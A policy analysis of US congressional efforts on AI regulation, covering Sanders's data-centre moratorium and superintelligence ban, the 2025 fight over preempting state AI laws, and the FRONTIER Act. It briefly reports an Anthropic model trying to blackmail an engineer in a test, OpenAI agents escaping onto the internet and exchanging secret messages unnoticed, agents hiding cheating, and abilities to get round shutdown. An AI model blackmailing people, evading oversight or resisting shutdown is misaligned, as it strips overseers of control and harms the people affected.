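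Moran has presented AI oversight as a way to stay ahead of China. In his 2025 article he warned that Beijing planned to dominate AI by 2030, and wrote that the United States, "not our adversaries", must set the boundaries for the technology. He said he was not calling for "sweeping regulation". He does not appear to have said publicly whether he would support an agreement with China. His position would allow the United States to ask China to accept American boundaries, but probably not to give China an equal say in setting them.

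His fellow Republicans on the China committee have at least heard the argument for treating some AI risks separately from the race. At the committee's June 2025 hearing, *Algorithms and Authoritarians*, Beall (2025) testified that the United States was in two races with China, a familiar competition for commercial, military and political advantage and an unprecedented race towards superintelligence. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about a test in which an Anthropic model had tried to blackmail an engineer. When Anthropic's witness tried to reassure him, Dunn replied he was not sure he felt much better, according to *Congress Asks Better Questions*. A member who accepts Beall's distinction could try to win the first race and still support limits on the second.

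Trump has since made it easier for Republicans to support talks. On 20 November, the day after meeting Xi, he said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI (jacquesthibs, *Trump on superintelligence*, 2026).

Moran's reporting bill could support a modest agreement in which the two governments warned each other of dangerous AI incidents, because the US government would have to know about an incident before it could share a warning. But the bill would give developers seven days to report, and an AI agent that had escaped onto the internet could do a great deal of damage in that time. The agreement would need a much shorter deadline, probably hours.

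## Progressives who want to restrain the AI industry

The safety-minded members' bills would mostly let companies keep building larger models under government monitoring, but some progressive tech critics would make them stop. Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, want to ban superintelligence permanently. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York has joined Sanders in trying to halt new data centres. Massachusetts senators Elizabeth Warren and Ed Markey share much of their distrust of the industry.

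### Who profits and who decides

Sanders argues in *AI Is a Threat to Everything the American People Hold Dear* that a handful of billionaires are building AI to increase their own wealth and power, while everyone else suffers the harms. The harms he lists include lost jobs, lonelier teenagers, surveillance, faked videos of politicians and higher electricity bills. He blames Congress's inaction on the more than $185 million that he says the industry has spent to prevent regulation.

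His evidence on jobs is mostly predictions by technology executives, such as Elon Musk's remark that AI and robots will replace all jobs. Executives who sell AI have a reason to exaggerate what it can do, so their predictions are better evidence of what they are trying to build than of how many people will lose work.

The complaint about energy is better founded. Sanders says Meta's planned data centre in Louisiana will use as much electricity as 1.6 million homes. Demand on that scale requires new power stations and transmission lines, and households may pay for some of them, depending on how state regulators divide the costs.

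Public opinion also supports his position. He cites a Quinnipiac poll in which only 5 percent of Americans thought the people leading AI development represented their interests, and 65 percent opposed a new data centre in their community.

Progressives have proposed separate remedies for several of these problems. In June 2026 Sanders introduced a bill to create a public investment fund, paid for by a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). He and Mark Takano of California also want a standard 32-hour working week with no loss of pay. These ideas would do far more for workers than Hawley's layoff reports but would be much harder to pass.

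Markey's AI Civil Rights Act targets discrimination by software that helps decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Steptoe's *Federal AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as pending in June. In October Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez and Jeff Merkley of Oregon released the Ban Flock Act, which would stop federal agencies from using automatic licence plate readers.

### When extinction joined the list

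In December 2025 Sanders called for a national pause on new data centres, arguing that AI was moving too fast for the public and policymakers to keep up, according to Newser's *Sanders Calls for a Halt to AI Data Center Construction* (2025). By March 2026 he was citing the risk of extinction in a bill. The findings of the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026) quote AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that AI wipes out humanity. But most of the findings are about jobs and billionaires, and Sanders discussed extinction last in his newspaper article, after electricity bills.

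On 3 September, Sen. Bernie Sanders and Casar announced plans for a bill devoted to loss of control, five days before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic set off the rush in Congress. The release from Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, relies heavily on the OpenAI incident in July. According to the release, more than 1,000 AI agents got onto the internet and sent each other tens of thousands of secret messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice.

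Sanders already thought that a few rich men should not make decisions for everybody else, so the new worry that one of those decisions could be fatal fitted easily with his existing views. In its release, his office still attacks "Big Tech oligarchs".

### Halting new data centres

Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez announced the moratorium bill on 25 March 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI Data Center Moratorium Introduced by Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez* (2026) called it the first of its kind. The bill would freeze the construction and upgrading of any data centre that develops or runs AI models at scale. It would also cover most other sites that draw more than 20 megawatts, roughly the demand of 16,000 American homes, and have the dense racks or liquid cooling that AI chips need. Companies could keep training models in their existing data centres, but probably could not refit them with newer chips.

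The freeze would last until Congress passed laws that:

- require federal approval of AI products before release;
- prevent AI from displacing workers and share the industry's wealth with the public;
- stop new data centres from raising electricity bills or harming the environment; and
- give local communities a veto over new sites, end government subsidies and require union jobs.

One of those laws would also have to end the moratorium expressly. Since most bills need 60 votes for cloture in the Senate, 41 senators could keep it in place indefinitely, even if the other conditions had been met.

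The bill is a crude protection against dangerous AI because it would stop companies that want to run harmless translation services as well as those that want to train frontier models. But one of its clauses could help with verification. The Energy Department would publish quarterly reports on every AI data centre, including its energy use, and could send inspectors. Energy use roughly indicates how much computing a site can do, so the reports would give other governments some of the information they would want about the United States.

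The Senate sent the bill to the Commerce Committee on the day Sanders introduced it and had taken no further action by June, according to Congress Docket's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. PolicyRisk reports that it had no cosponsors in April, so neither Warren nor Markey had signed on. Many senators may dislike data centres, but almost none wanted to sponsor a national moratorium.

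### What the superintelligence bill would ban

Sanders and Casar unveiled the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), even if the effort fails, it shows that Sanders believes there is an audience for much more aggressive AI policy. The bill's terms in the table come from Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

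| Kind of system | How the bill identifies it | What would happen |
|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | Beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity | Permanent ban on building or deploying it |
| Systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics" | Signs include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans and modifying its own functions | Ban |
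| Advanced AI | 10²⁵ or more calculations in training | Immediate pause, then federal approval |

The bill in the third row would have the largest immediate effect. Its threshold is a tenth of the one in Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill, and reaching it costs about $14 million, which many companies can afford. OpenAI probably passed it with GPT-4 in 2023. The bill would stop every leading company from training its next large model, though Casar says it would not pause all AI and that he is excited about possible medical breakthroughs.

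The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. That could take a long time, because the department would have to hire scarce experts from the companies it regulates. The Department of Homeland Security opened within months of the law that created it, but it was formed by merging 22 existing agencies. Senators who wanted to prolong the pause could hold up the AI department's nominees, and a president who opposed the pause could shorten it by appointing people to write weak rules quickly.

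After the pause, any company that built or sold advanced AI would need a charter from the department. The company would have to submit plans before developing a system and get the department's final approval before releasing it to the public. Hawley and Blumenthal's bill would not give the Energy Department such a veto.

The department would also monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle, with advice from a board of experts. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of 3 September, says that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as getting round a shutdown command. If anyone built a superintelligence, the department would supervise its destruction. The summary does not explain how officials would destroy a superintelligence that resisted, so the bill depends on catching such a system early.

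People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which presumably means the government would dissolve them. The prison term is probably the better deterrent, because a government might hesitate to dissolve Google over what one laboratory did, and fines do little to deter an engineer whose employer pays them.

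The bill would also require the new department to work with the State Department towards international agreements to ban superintelligence. The September summary also lists export controls and cooperation with allies as ways to prevent anyone from building it abroad. A president might treat the requirement to negotiate as advice, as presidents have done with similar requirements.

Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill. One, Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, said the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe. Brendan Steinhauser's Alliance for Secure AI, which wants a deal between Trump and Xi, praised the sponsors but preferred "a more measured approach". Cappelletti reported that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican Congress, and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it in January.

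### Is the definition workable?

"Human cognitive performance" could mean the performance of an average adult or of the best expert in each field, and AI reaches the first standard much sooner than the second. The sponsors seem to have noticed this ambiguity. Their summary of 3 September covered any system that could "match or exceed" humans across a broad range of tasks, which arguably described models already on sale. The later version requires a system to beat humans at most tasks.

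The precursor characteristics raise a similar difficulty. Axios reported that OpenAI's agents tried to hide their cheating in July, so a strict ban on systems that deceive humans could cover existing models. Officials would have to decide how much deception to allow.

Vague standards are common in law, and regulators often make them precise later. But American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and defendants facing a 20-year sentence would have a strong reason to challenge the law. The pause would be easier to enforce because a company can count its calculations, though better methods could let a developer build a dangerous model with fewer calculations.

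Trump added to the confusion in September when he told the United Nations that he would call all AI "superintelligence", because "artificial" makes it sound fake.

### Would a ban hand the lead to China?

Casar acknowledges that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a mandatory US pause without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes his complaint that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. That is a fair criticism of self-regulation, but it does not address what would happen if China did not pause too.

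The sponsors' own evidence partly supports their critics. The March bill cites Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic as industry leaders who favour a pause, but it reports that both would support one only if other countries slowed down too. The September bill would start the pause immediately, whatever other countries did.

Sanders responds that avoiding the most dangerous AI will require cooperation with China. He points out that Ronald Reagan, whom he calls an "arch-conservative", negotiated a nuclear treaty with the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev. The comparison is good evidence that rivals can agree, but weaker evidence for pausing before reaching an agreement. American negotiators began talks on medium-range missiles in 1981, and Reagan put new missiles in Europe during the talks. He and Gorbachev signed the treaty in 1987.

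A better defence of the bill starts from Trump's claim that the United States leads China "by a lot". If he is right, American companies are the most likely to build an uncontrollable system first, and an American pause would remove the most immediate danger even if China ignored it, but only until China caught up. If that took a year, the pause would allow a year for negotiation, and the chip controls that the hawks want might extend that. After that, the United States would need an agreement or would have to decide whether to resume development from a weaker position.

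### Sanders, Warren and Beijing

Sanders talks about China mainly as a country that faces the same danger as the United States. He urged Trump to work with Xi on limits on AI, including a ban on superintelligence. Ro Khanna of California, the senior Democrat on the House China committee, called for a more modest agreement on "basic inspections and safety standards" during Xi's visit in September.

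Warren talks about China much more as a military rival. She backs all three of the hawks' chip bills, but she also signed the senators' September call for an AI agreement with Beijing. These positions are compatible if the agreement limits what both countries build without requiring either to supply the other.

Congress took much the same view of the Soviet Union, and few senators thought that a treaty with Moscow obliged the United States to sell it advanced technology. In 1987 House members smashed a Toshiba radio outside the Capitol because a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviets machine tools that could make submarine propellers quieter. Reagan and Gorbachev signed a missile treaty that December, and the Senate approved it by 93 votes to 5 the next year.

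Sanders is less opposed to chip controls than his language about cooperation suggests. His moratorium bill would ban exports of AI computing hardware to any country without laws comparable to those it would require in the United States. Read literally, the ban would cut off Britain and Japan as well as China, since probably no country has laws that meet all the bill's conditions on jobs, wealth and energy.

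The difference between Sanders and Warren would matter if Beijing asked for chips in return for limits on AI. Under Sanders's bill, China could regain access to chips by passing comparable laws. Warren worries about how the Chinese military would use the chips, and Chinese laws on safety or jobs would not remove that worry. She would probably find it easier to offer China lower tariffs than chips.

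### Would progressives accept a narrow accord?

An agreement with China could reduce the risk of catastrophe while leaving the AI companies as rich and powerful as before. The March bill suggests that Sanders would find this inadequate, because safety rules alone would not lift the freeze on data centres. But the pause in the September bill would end once the new department was running and had written its rules, with no condition about jobs, wealth or electricity bills. Sanders appears willing to deal with the danger separately from those issues, even through a president who he says has "very little understanding" of it.

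Progressives could therefore fairly easily support a modest agreement on incident warnings or inspections, and Khanna has already asked for roughly that. They could keep pursuing the wealth tax and a shorter working week in other bills.

Progressives would be more likely to oppose the law implementing a more ambitious international agreement. The Independent reports that progressives such as Sanders argue that states must be free to restrict AI. If Republicans demanded broad preemption in exchange for their votes, progressives might see the agreement as another attempt to get rid of state AI laws. Casar would presumably also object if the agreement relied on companies to enforce its limits on themselves.

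Even a strict cap on training could help the largest companies, because it would make it harder for a newcomer to overtake OpenAI or Google, which could keep selling the models they had already built. Progressives might ask for a tax on those profits in exchange for their votes, but each such concession would make the bill harder for Republicans to support.

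## Would Republicans accept limits on AI companies? The 2025 votes on state AI laws

On 1 July 2025, 52 of the Senate's 53 Republicans joined every Democrat in voting to remove the state-law moratorium, a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for years. Some of the largest AI companies had badly wanted the moratorium, but the vote does not prove that Republicans would restrain them. Only about four of the 52 had firmly opposed the moratorium in public beforehand, and only two of those four have done much to promote federal rules on AI.

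### Ten years inside a tax bill

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a conservative-leaning think tank, first proposed the moratorium on state AI laws in 2024, according to AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025). In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year version into the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending bill that contained much of Trump's agenda.

The clause covered almost any state law on AI models or "automated decision systems". That included rules on software that helps decide who gets a job, a home or government benefits, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation would be blocked by House-passed Trump agenda bill provision*. House Republicans added an exemption for state laws that impose criminal penalties, IAPP reported.

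The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Republicans split 215 to 2 and no Democrat voted for it, according to the House Republican Cloakroom (2025). Republicans Thomas Massie of Kentucky and Warren Davidson of Ohio voted no, and Andy Harris of Maryland voted present. The dissent was about the deficit, according to the Washington Examiner's *House passes landmark 'one big, beautiful bill' to deliver Trump's tax cuts* (2025).

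This vote is poor evidence of what House Republicans thought about AI. Few of them would have voted down their president's main bill over one clause, and Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had not known the clause was there. She promised to vote no if the bill came back with the moratorium in it. That was a serious threat, because the House passed the Senate's version in July by only 218 to 214, according to the Clerk of the House, and two members switching from yes to no would have defeated it.

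### The broadband condition

Republicans were using reconciliation, a procedure that lets a budget bill pass the Senate by a simple majority without a filibuster. Under the Byrd Rule, each provision in such a bill has to bear directly on the budget. A plain ban on enforcing state laws would probably have broken that rule.

In early June Cruz rewrote the clause as a condition on federal funding. A state that wanted money from a new $500 million fund for AI infrastructure would have to stop enforcing its AI laws for ten years. The fund would be part of an existing $42.45 billion programme to extend broadband, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

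The Senate parliamentarian, who advises on the rules, accepted the rewrite, but senators then disputed how much money a state could lose. Cruz said only the $500 million was at risk. According to The Texas Tribune (2025), Maria Cantwell said a loophole put all $42 billion at risk. Axios' *Senators say parliamentarian has reopened AI pause review* (2025) reported that by 26 June the parliamentarian had reopened her review amid confusion over the amount. She later cleared the text again.

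The moratorium's effect depended on whether it put only $500 million at stake, as Cruz said, or the full broadband programme, as Cantwell said. Shared equally, $500 million comes to $10 million a state. California would hardly give up its AI laws for that, so the moratorium would have done little in the states with the strictest laws. The full programme averages about $850 million a state, which few governors could refuse, so a moratorium tied to it would have been close to a ban on state AI laws.

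Her warning also gave Republicans a reason to object that had nothing to do with AI. A week before the vote, Axios (2025) reported that Republicans who had championed the broadband programme were trying to work out how the clause would affect grants in their own states.

### Who opposed it, and why

Almost all Democrats opposed the moratorium because Congress was offering no federal protections to replace the state laws. Ed Markey and Elizabeth Warren also argued that it broke the Senate's budget rules, according to Carrier Management (2025).

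Conservative opponents had more varied reasons. Mike Davis, an activist who appeared on Steve Bannon's programme, said the moratorium would let technology companies censor conservatives, because it threatened state laws against such censorship. Hawley called the moratorium "really terrible policy" and said people needed more rights over their data and creative work in the age of AI, not fewer, NOTUS reported.

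A group of hardline House conservatives wrote to Senate Republicans that Congress was still "actively investigating" AI and did not fully understand it, according to a news report on the blog Spiegelstuff (2025). They thought Congress therefore should not stop the states from regulating AI. Cruz had said something very similar about Congress's understanding of AI in 2023, but he concluded that Congress should not regulate it.

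Seventeen Republican governors (2025) defended laws their states had already passed. Arkansas had banned sexually explicit AI images of real people, and Utah required companies to tell people when they were dealing with AI. The governors accepted that the United States was competing with China over AI but wrote that it "should not sacrifice the health, safety, and prosperity of its people". Attorneys general from both parties also objected to the moratorium, which would have taken away some of their power to enforce state laws.

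Child-safety groups probably did the most to make the moratorium embarrassing to support. PBS reported that parents whose children had died after online harms asked senators to remove it. Senators who kept it would have had to tell these parents that state law must wait ten years, which is much harder than telling a trade association that its members must hire more lawyers.

The moratorium was a top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, and Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, also supported it. JD Vance said he could "go both ways". He did not want California to control AI, but he wanted to protect Nashville's country musicians.

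The best argument for the moratorium was that a state's AI law usually affects other states too. "AI doesn't understand state borders," said Bernie Moreno, an Ohio Republican (Fortune, 2025). A developer usually releases the same model across the country, so strict rules in one large state can in effect apply everywhere. That is a good reason for a national standard, but the moratorium did not contain one.

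### The Cruz–Blackburn deal

On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Blackburn agreed on a weaker version that cut the pause to five years and tried to protect state laws on children's online safety, child sexual abuse material and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness. Blackburn cared especially about the last because Tennessee had passed a law in 2024 to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices.

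The text, which the Congressional Record (2025) reproduces, had three weaknesses from the states' point of view:

- It protected these subjects only as examples of "generally applicable" law. A court might have decided that a state law written specifically about AI did not qualify.
- Even a general law could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems. The text did not define this phrase, so companies could have challenged almost any law they disliked.
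- If a state took some of the new money and then broke the pause, the Commerce Department could take back "grant funds awarded" to it. The clause did not say that this meant only the new money.

LawAI, a legal research group, concluded that the text probably failed to protect the laws it was meant to exempt. Cantwell warned that the burden test could also damage thousands of pending lawsuits against social media companies, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Says Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment Does Nothing to Protect*. A coalition of over 130 organizations (2025) raised similar concerns in a letter to Senate leaders on 30 June.

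Blackburn abandoned the deal within about a day. She said Congress could not block state laws "until Congress passes federally preemptive legislation" on children's safety and online privacy, according to MeriTalk.

### The 99–1 vote

Cruz spoke on the Senate floor just after 4 a.m. on 1 July, during an all-night session of votes on amendments. He said that Trump had called the deal "a terrific agreement" and that it "would have passed easily" if the other side had not backed out. He also said, without offering evidence, that China hated the deal.

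Since many of his colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", he then withdrew the five-year text and suggested that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote. In a voice vote, senators call out together and the clerk records no names. Blackburn asked for a roll call instead, and at 4:24 the Senate adopted her amendment by 99 to 1, according to the Senate Press Gallery (2025).

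By then a vote to keep the moratorium would have been pointless, because its sponsor had conceded and would vote to remove it. Such a vote could still have annoyed people in a senator's home state, because the 17 governors who had signed the letter led states that elected 32 of the 53 Republican senators.

Thom Tillis, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against removing the moratorium. He had said that leaving gave him the "pure freedom to call balls and strikes as I see fit", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. In September 2026 he suggested that Congress turn some of the industry's own safety rules into law, which made him more open to federal rules than some of the senators who had voted to remove the moratorium.

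### How many Republicans were firmly against it?

Statements made before Cruz gave up are much better evidence than the roll call, because the outcome was still in doubt then. The Texas Tribune named four Republican senators among the strongest opponents, and two more expressed some sympathy.

| Senator | Position before the vote | Firm opponent? |
|---|---|---|
| Josh Hawley, Missouri | Promised to strip the moratorium from the bill, or bring another bill to do it | Yes |
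| Rand Paul, Kentucky | Said he would support an amendment to remove it | Yes |
| Ron Johnson, Wisconsin | Among the "most ardent opponents", according to The Texas Tribune | Yes |
| Marsha Blackburn, Tennessee | Led the opposition, but briefly accepted five years | Mostly |
| John Cornyn, Texas | "Been concerned" about the effect on a new Texas law | No |
| Rick Scott, Florida | Would not commit himself, but "likes states' rights" | No |

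About four Republican senators firmly opposed the moratorium, or six counting Cornyn and Scott. Others may have objected privately. AP reported that the moratorium had seemed likely to pass until a conservative campaign reduced its support, so some Republicans had probably changed their minds by the last weekend of June. But at least 46 of the 52 Republicans who voted to remove the moratorium do not appear to have taken a clear public stand against it.

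Four Republican votes may have been just enough to remove the original ten-year moratorium, since they would have made 51 if all 47 Democrats had voted the same way. Without Blackburn there would have been 50, and an amendment fails on a tie unless the vice president votes for it. This helps explain why Cruz worked so hard to satisfy her.

It also casts some doubt on his claim that the deal would have passed easily. If Hawley, Paul and Johnson had still voted no, Cruz would have needed all 50 other Republicans and Vance's tie-breaking vote. The deal could have passed easily only if the five-year version had won over some of those three or a few Democrats.

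### Could the same votes restrain the companies?

Blackburn's amendment only struck section 40012 of the bill, including its $500 million for AI infrastructure. It placed no duty on any company. A senator could vote for it because they thought the states were doing a good job, because they wanted Congress to write the rules itself, or because the broadband condition threatened a grant.

The vote is weak evidence of support for federal rules. Cornyn, for example, worried about the moratorium's effect on Texas law but was also reluctant to impose any federal regulation on AI, because he doubted that Congress could keep up with the technology. Cantwell was more hopeful, saying the vote would allow the two parties to work together on a national framework, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*.

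The four firm opponents are also unlikely to provide the votes to pass such a framework. Democrats will need four Republicans to reach 60 votes in January 2027, but Blackburn is leaving the Senate for Tennessee. Paul is a libertarian who usually votes against federal regulation, and Johnson is nearly as skeptical of it. Hawley is the only one of the four who is both staying and committed to federal testing of AI.

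Stopping a bill also takes fewer Republicans than passing one. In 2025 a united Democratic minority needed only a few Republican votes to block a measure, because the budget procedure required a simple majority. New limits on AI companies would normally need 60 Senate votes to end debate, and then either the president's signature or a veto override.

The vote gives even less reason to expect Republican support for an agreement with China. The governors' letter defending their own laws also endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance." Daniel Cochrane of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed the moratorium, told AP that everyone in the conservative movement agreed on the need to beat China and differed only about how.

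The argument for states' rights could even be used against an international agreement. In 1920 the Supreme Court upheld a treaty on migratory birds, although Missouri argued that hunting was a matter for the states. An AI treaty could give Congress a basis for overriding state laws, and a senator who voted to protect those laws in 2025 might oppose it. An agreement that set minimum standards and let states go further would mostly avoid this problem.

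Still, the episode shows that the AI industry can lose in a Republican Congress. Cruz had the backing of the White House's technology advisers, Republican leaders in both chambers and some of the richest companies in the world. He lost partly because his opponents could describe the moratorium as a favor to those companies, and many Republicans did not want to be seen supporting one. That reluctance is useful to anyone proposing limits on AI, as long as the proposal does not seem to benefit California or China.

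### The second attempt, in the defence bill

In November 2025, House Republican leaders tried to add a block on state AI laws to the NDAA, with Trump's support. Hawley, Greene and Governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas objected within days, according to a news report on Spiegelstuff (2025).

Democrats also objected. In a letter of 26 November, the Office of Rep. Matsui (2025), a California Democrat, urged the leaders of both parties to keep a moratorium out of the defence bill. The office opposed a draft executive order on state AI laws, which had emerged the week before, in the same letter.

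The final defence bill did not include the measure. Hawley, Blackburn and Johnson were among the Republican senators who favoured leaving AI laws to the states, according to IBTimes UK's *Republicans Split Over AI Rules*. All three were among the four who had been firm in June, so they had kept their position through several months of White House pressure.

This defeat is weaker evidence about Republicans as a whole, though. Democrats could probably have kept the measure out even if every Republican had wanted it, because the Senate could not pass the defence bill without at least seven of their votes. Party leaders also dropped the measure without a vote, as they did with the GAIN AI Act, the China hawks' chip measure, in the same bill. As a result, neither the companies' critics nor the hawks could make their opponents record a vote.

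### Trump's executive order

On 11 December Trump tried to achieve by executive order some of what Congress had refused to pass. The order, published as the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), cannot cancel a state law. It tells federal officials to put pressure on states in several ways:

1. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to challenge state AI laws in court.
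2. The Commerce Department had 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws. The list had to include laws that make AI models alter truthful answers, and laws that force companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution.
3. States on the list would lose some of their broadband money, as far as federal law allowed. This was the "non-deployment" money, which does not pay for building networks.
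4. Other agencies would consider whether they could refuse grants to a state with a conflicting AI law unless it promised not to enforce that law while it received the money.
5. The Federal Communications Commission would consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state rules.

The order names only one state law as an example, a Colorado law against "algorithmic discrimination". But its language on disclosure could also apply to state laws that require frontier developers to publish their safety plans. If a court struck down such a law, companies would have fewer duties and the public would know less about the risks, at least until Congress passed a replacement.

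Michael Rubin and other lawyers at Latham & Watkins expected the order to face legal hurdles, which made its full effect uncertain (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2025). One hurdle concerns the argument that state AI laws unconstitutionally regulate business in other states. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California law on how farmers keep pigs, even though it mostly affected farms in other states. A state could cite that case to defend its rules for AI companies based elsewhere.

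The broadband condition has a different problem. Congress decides what states must do to receive federal money, and five months earlier the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to remove a very similar condition. A judge might not treat that vote as decisive, because a failed proposal is not a law. But it would be awkward for the government to argue that an older statute already authorised what the Senate had just rejected.

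The order could discourage states from passing new laws even if the federal government doesn't win in court. A legislature that expects a federal lawsuit and the loss of a grant may decide to wait. This is more likely in a small state that depends heavily on federal money than in California, which can afford to fight.

The order also asks two White House advisers to recommend a federal law that would override conflicting state laws. It exempts state laws on child safety, data centre infrastructure and the state's own use of AI from that recommendation, but not state laws on catastrophic risk. The exemptions limit only what the advisers could propose to Congress, so the task force could still sue over a child-safety law, and the Commerce Department could still put one on its list.

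Republicans in Congress remained divided, but the critics could not block the order the way they had blocked the moratorium in July, by voting with Democrats on an amendment. An executive order needs no vote in Congress, so to stop it they would have had to pass a law that Trump could veto.

House leaders went along with the White House, and several of the 2026 bills include some form of preemption. Blackburn tried to bargain. That December she summarised a proposal to preempt some state laws in exchange for federal duties on AI companies, which was roughly what she had wanted from Cruz in June.

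## Can the parties agree on binding federal AI rules? The bills of 2026

An international agreement limiting what American companies build would need a federal law to make them comply. Members of both parties came closest to writing one in the House, where Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced two versions of a bill on frontier models. In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar negotiated another text but did not publish it. None of these proposals had reached the House or Senate floor by early December 2026.

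### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

Obernolte and Trahan, with two more members from each party, released their Great American AI Act on 4 June as a 269-page discussion draft. They wrote that AI policy would last only "if it's written by both parties", according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft's central part would have required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to hire licensed private auditors to check them. Much of the draft dealt with other subjects, such as AI education and the notices employers give before mass layoffs.

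That part closely tracked laws in California and New York and a bill awaiting signature in Illinois, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. It would therefore have added fairly little to what these states already required of companies or were about to require. The draft would have changed more by preempting, for three years, every state law aimed specifically at AI development. That included a California law on publishing summaries of training data, which has little to do with catastrophes, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).

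The preemption clause drew most of the criticism. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours AI safeguards, ran advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position before the draft was released. Its president, Brad Carson, said the draft would turn the minimum that states now require into a federal maximum. The House Democrats' commission on AI called the draft inadequate, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). LawAI called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it in that form.

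The same six members introduced a much shorter bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. They had dropped the sections on education and jobs, narrowed the preemption and added a power to suspend dangerous models. Charlie Bullock of LawAI now called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", according to a Trahan press release on Capitol Releases. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticised the June draft, also came to view the bill favourably. ARI was less satisfied and titled its response *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026).

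The July bill, however, dropped the June draft's protection against retaliation for AI company employees who report violations, as *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* points out. Employees can still report an incident to the government in confidence, but they could lose their jobs if their employer found out. This is a serious omission because much of what outsiders know about concerns inside the companies came from staff who spoke up.

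The table compares the two House texts with the Senate draft, as Stan describes it from a Reuters report.

| | June draft | FRONTIER Act (July) | Senate draft (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Frontier developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | Frontier developers that spent at least $1 billion on AI and earned over $50 million in three years | Developers of the most advanced models |
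| How they are checked | Licensed private auditors | Yearly private audits; licensed verifiers for the very largest | Negotiators disagreed over who should run the tests |
| Who enforces | Commerce Department; federal and state attorneys general | The same | Under negotiation |
| Can the government stop a model? | No emergency power | Yes, for an imminent catastrophic risk | Yes, if judged unsafe |
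| State laws | Preempts laws on AI development for three years | Permanently preempts three kinds of rule on catastrophic risk | Preempts state AI laws |

### How the FRONTIER Act's checks would work

The bill would place more duties on larger companies. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations would have to publish a report on the model when releasing it and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Developers in the $1 billion tier would also have to publish and follow a safety plan, and pay for a yearly audit of their compliance with it.

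The strictest checks would apply to a third group, companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI and earned more than $5 billion over three years. Each would hire an "independent verification organization" licensed by the Commerce Department. This verifier would judge whether the company's precautions were good enough, including those for models the company uses only internally, and report at least every six months.

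Both upper tiers depend on revenue as well as spending, so a company with nothing to sell could spend $20 billion on training and not have to write a safety plan, although it would still have to report incidents. When Safe Superintelligence was founded in 2024, it planned to sell nothing until it had built superintelligence.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lets officials raise the thresholds but not lower them, so the compute threshold could also miss dangerous models as training methods improve.

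The verifiers would apply an unusual standard, under which a company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with a 1 percent chance of causing 50,000 deaths, for example, has an expected toll of 500 deaths. If a verifier valued each life at $13 million, roughly the figure the US Transportation Department uses, the expected loss would be $6.5 billion. A popular model could easily be worth more than that to its users, so it could pass. By the same arithmetic, a 1 percent chance of killing everyone in the United States would be an expected loss of about $44 trillion, and almost no model could pass.

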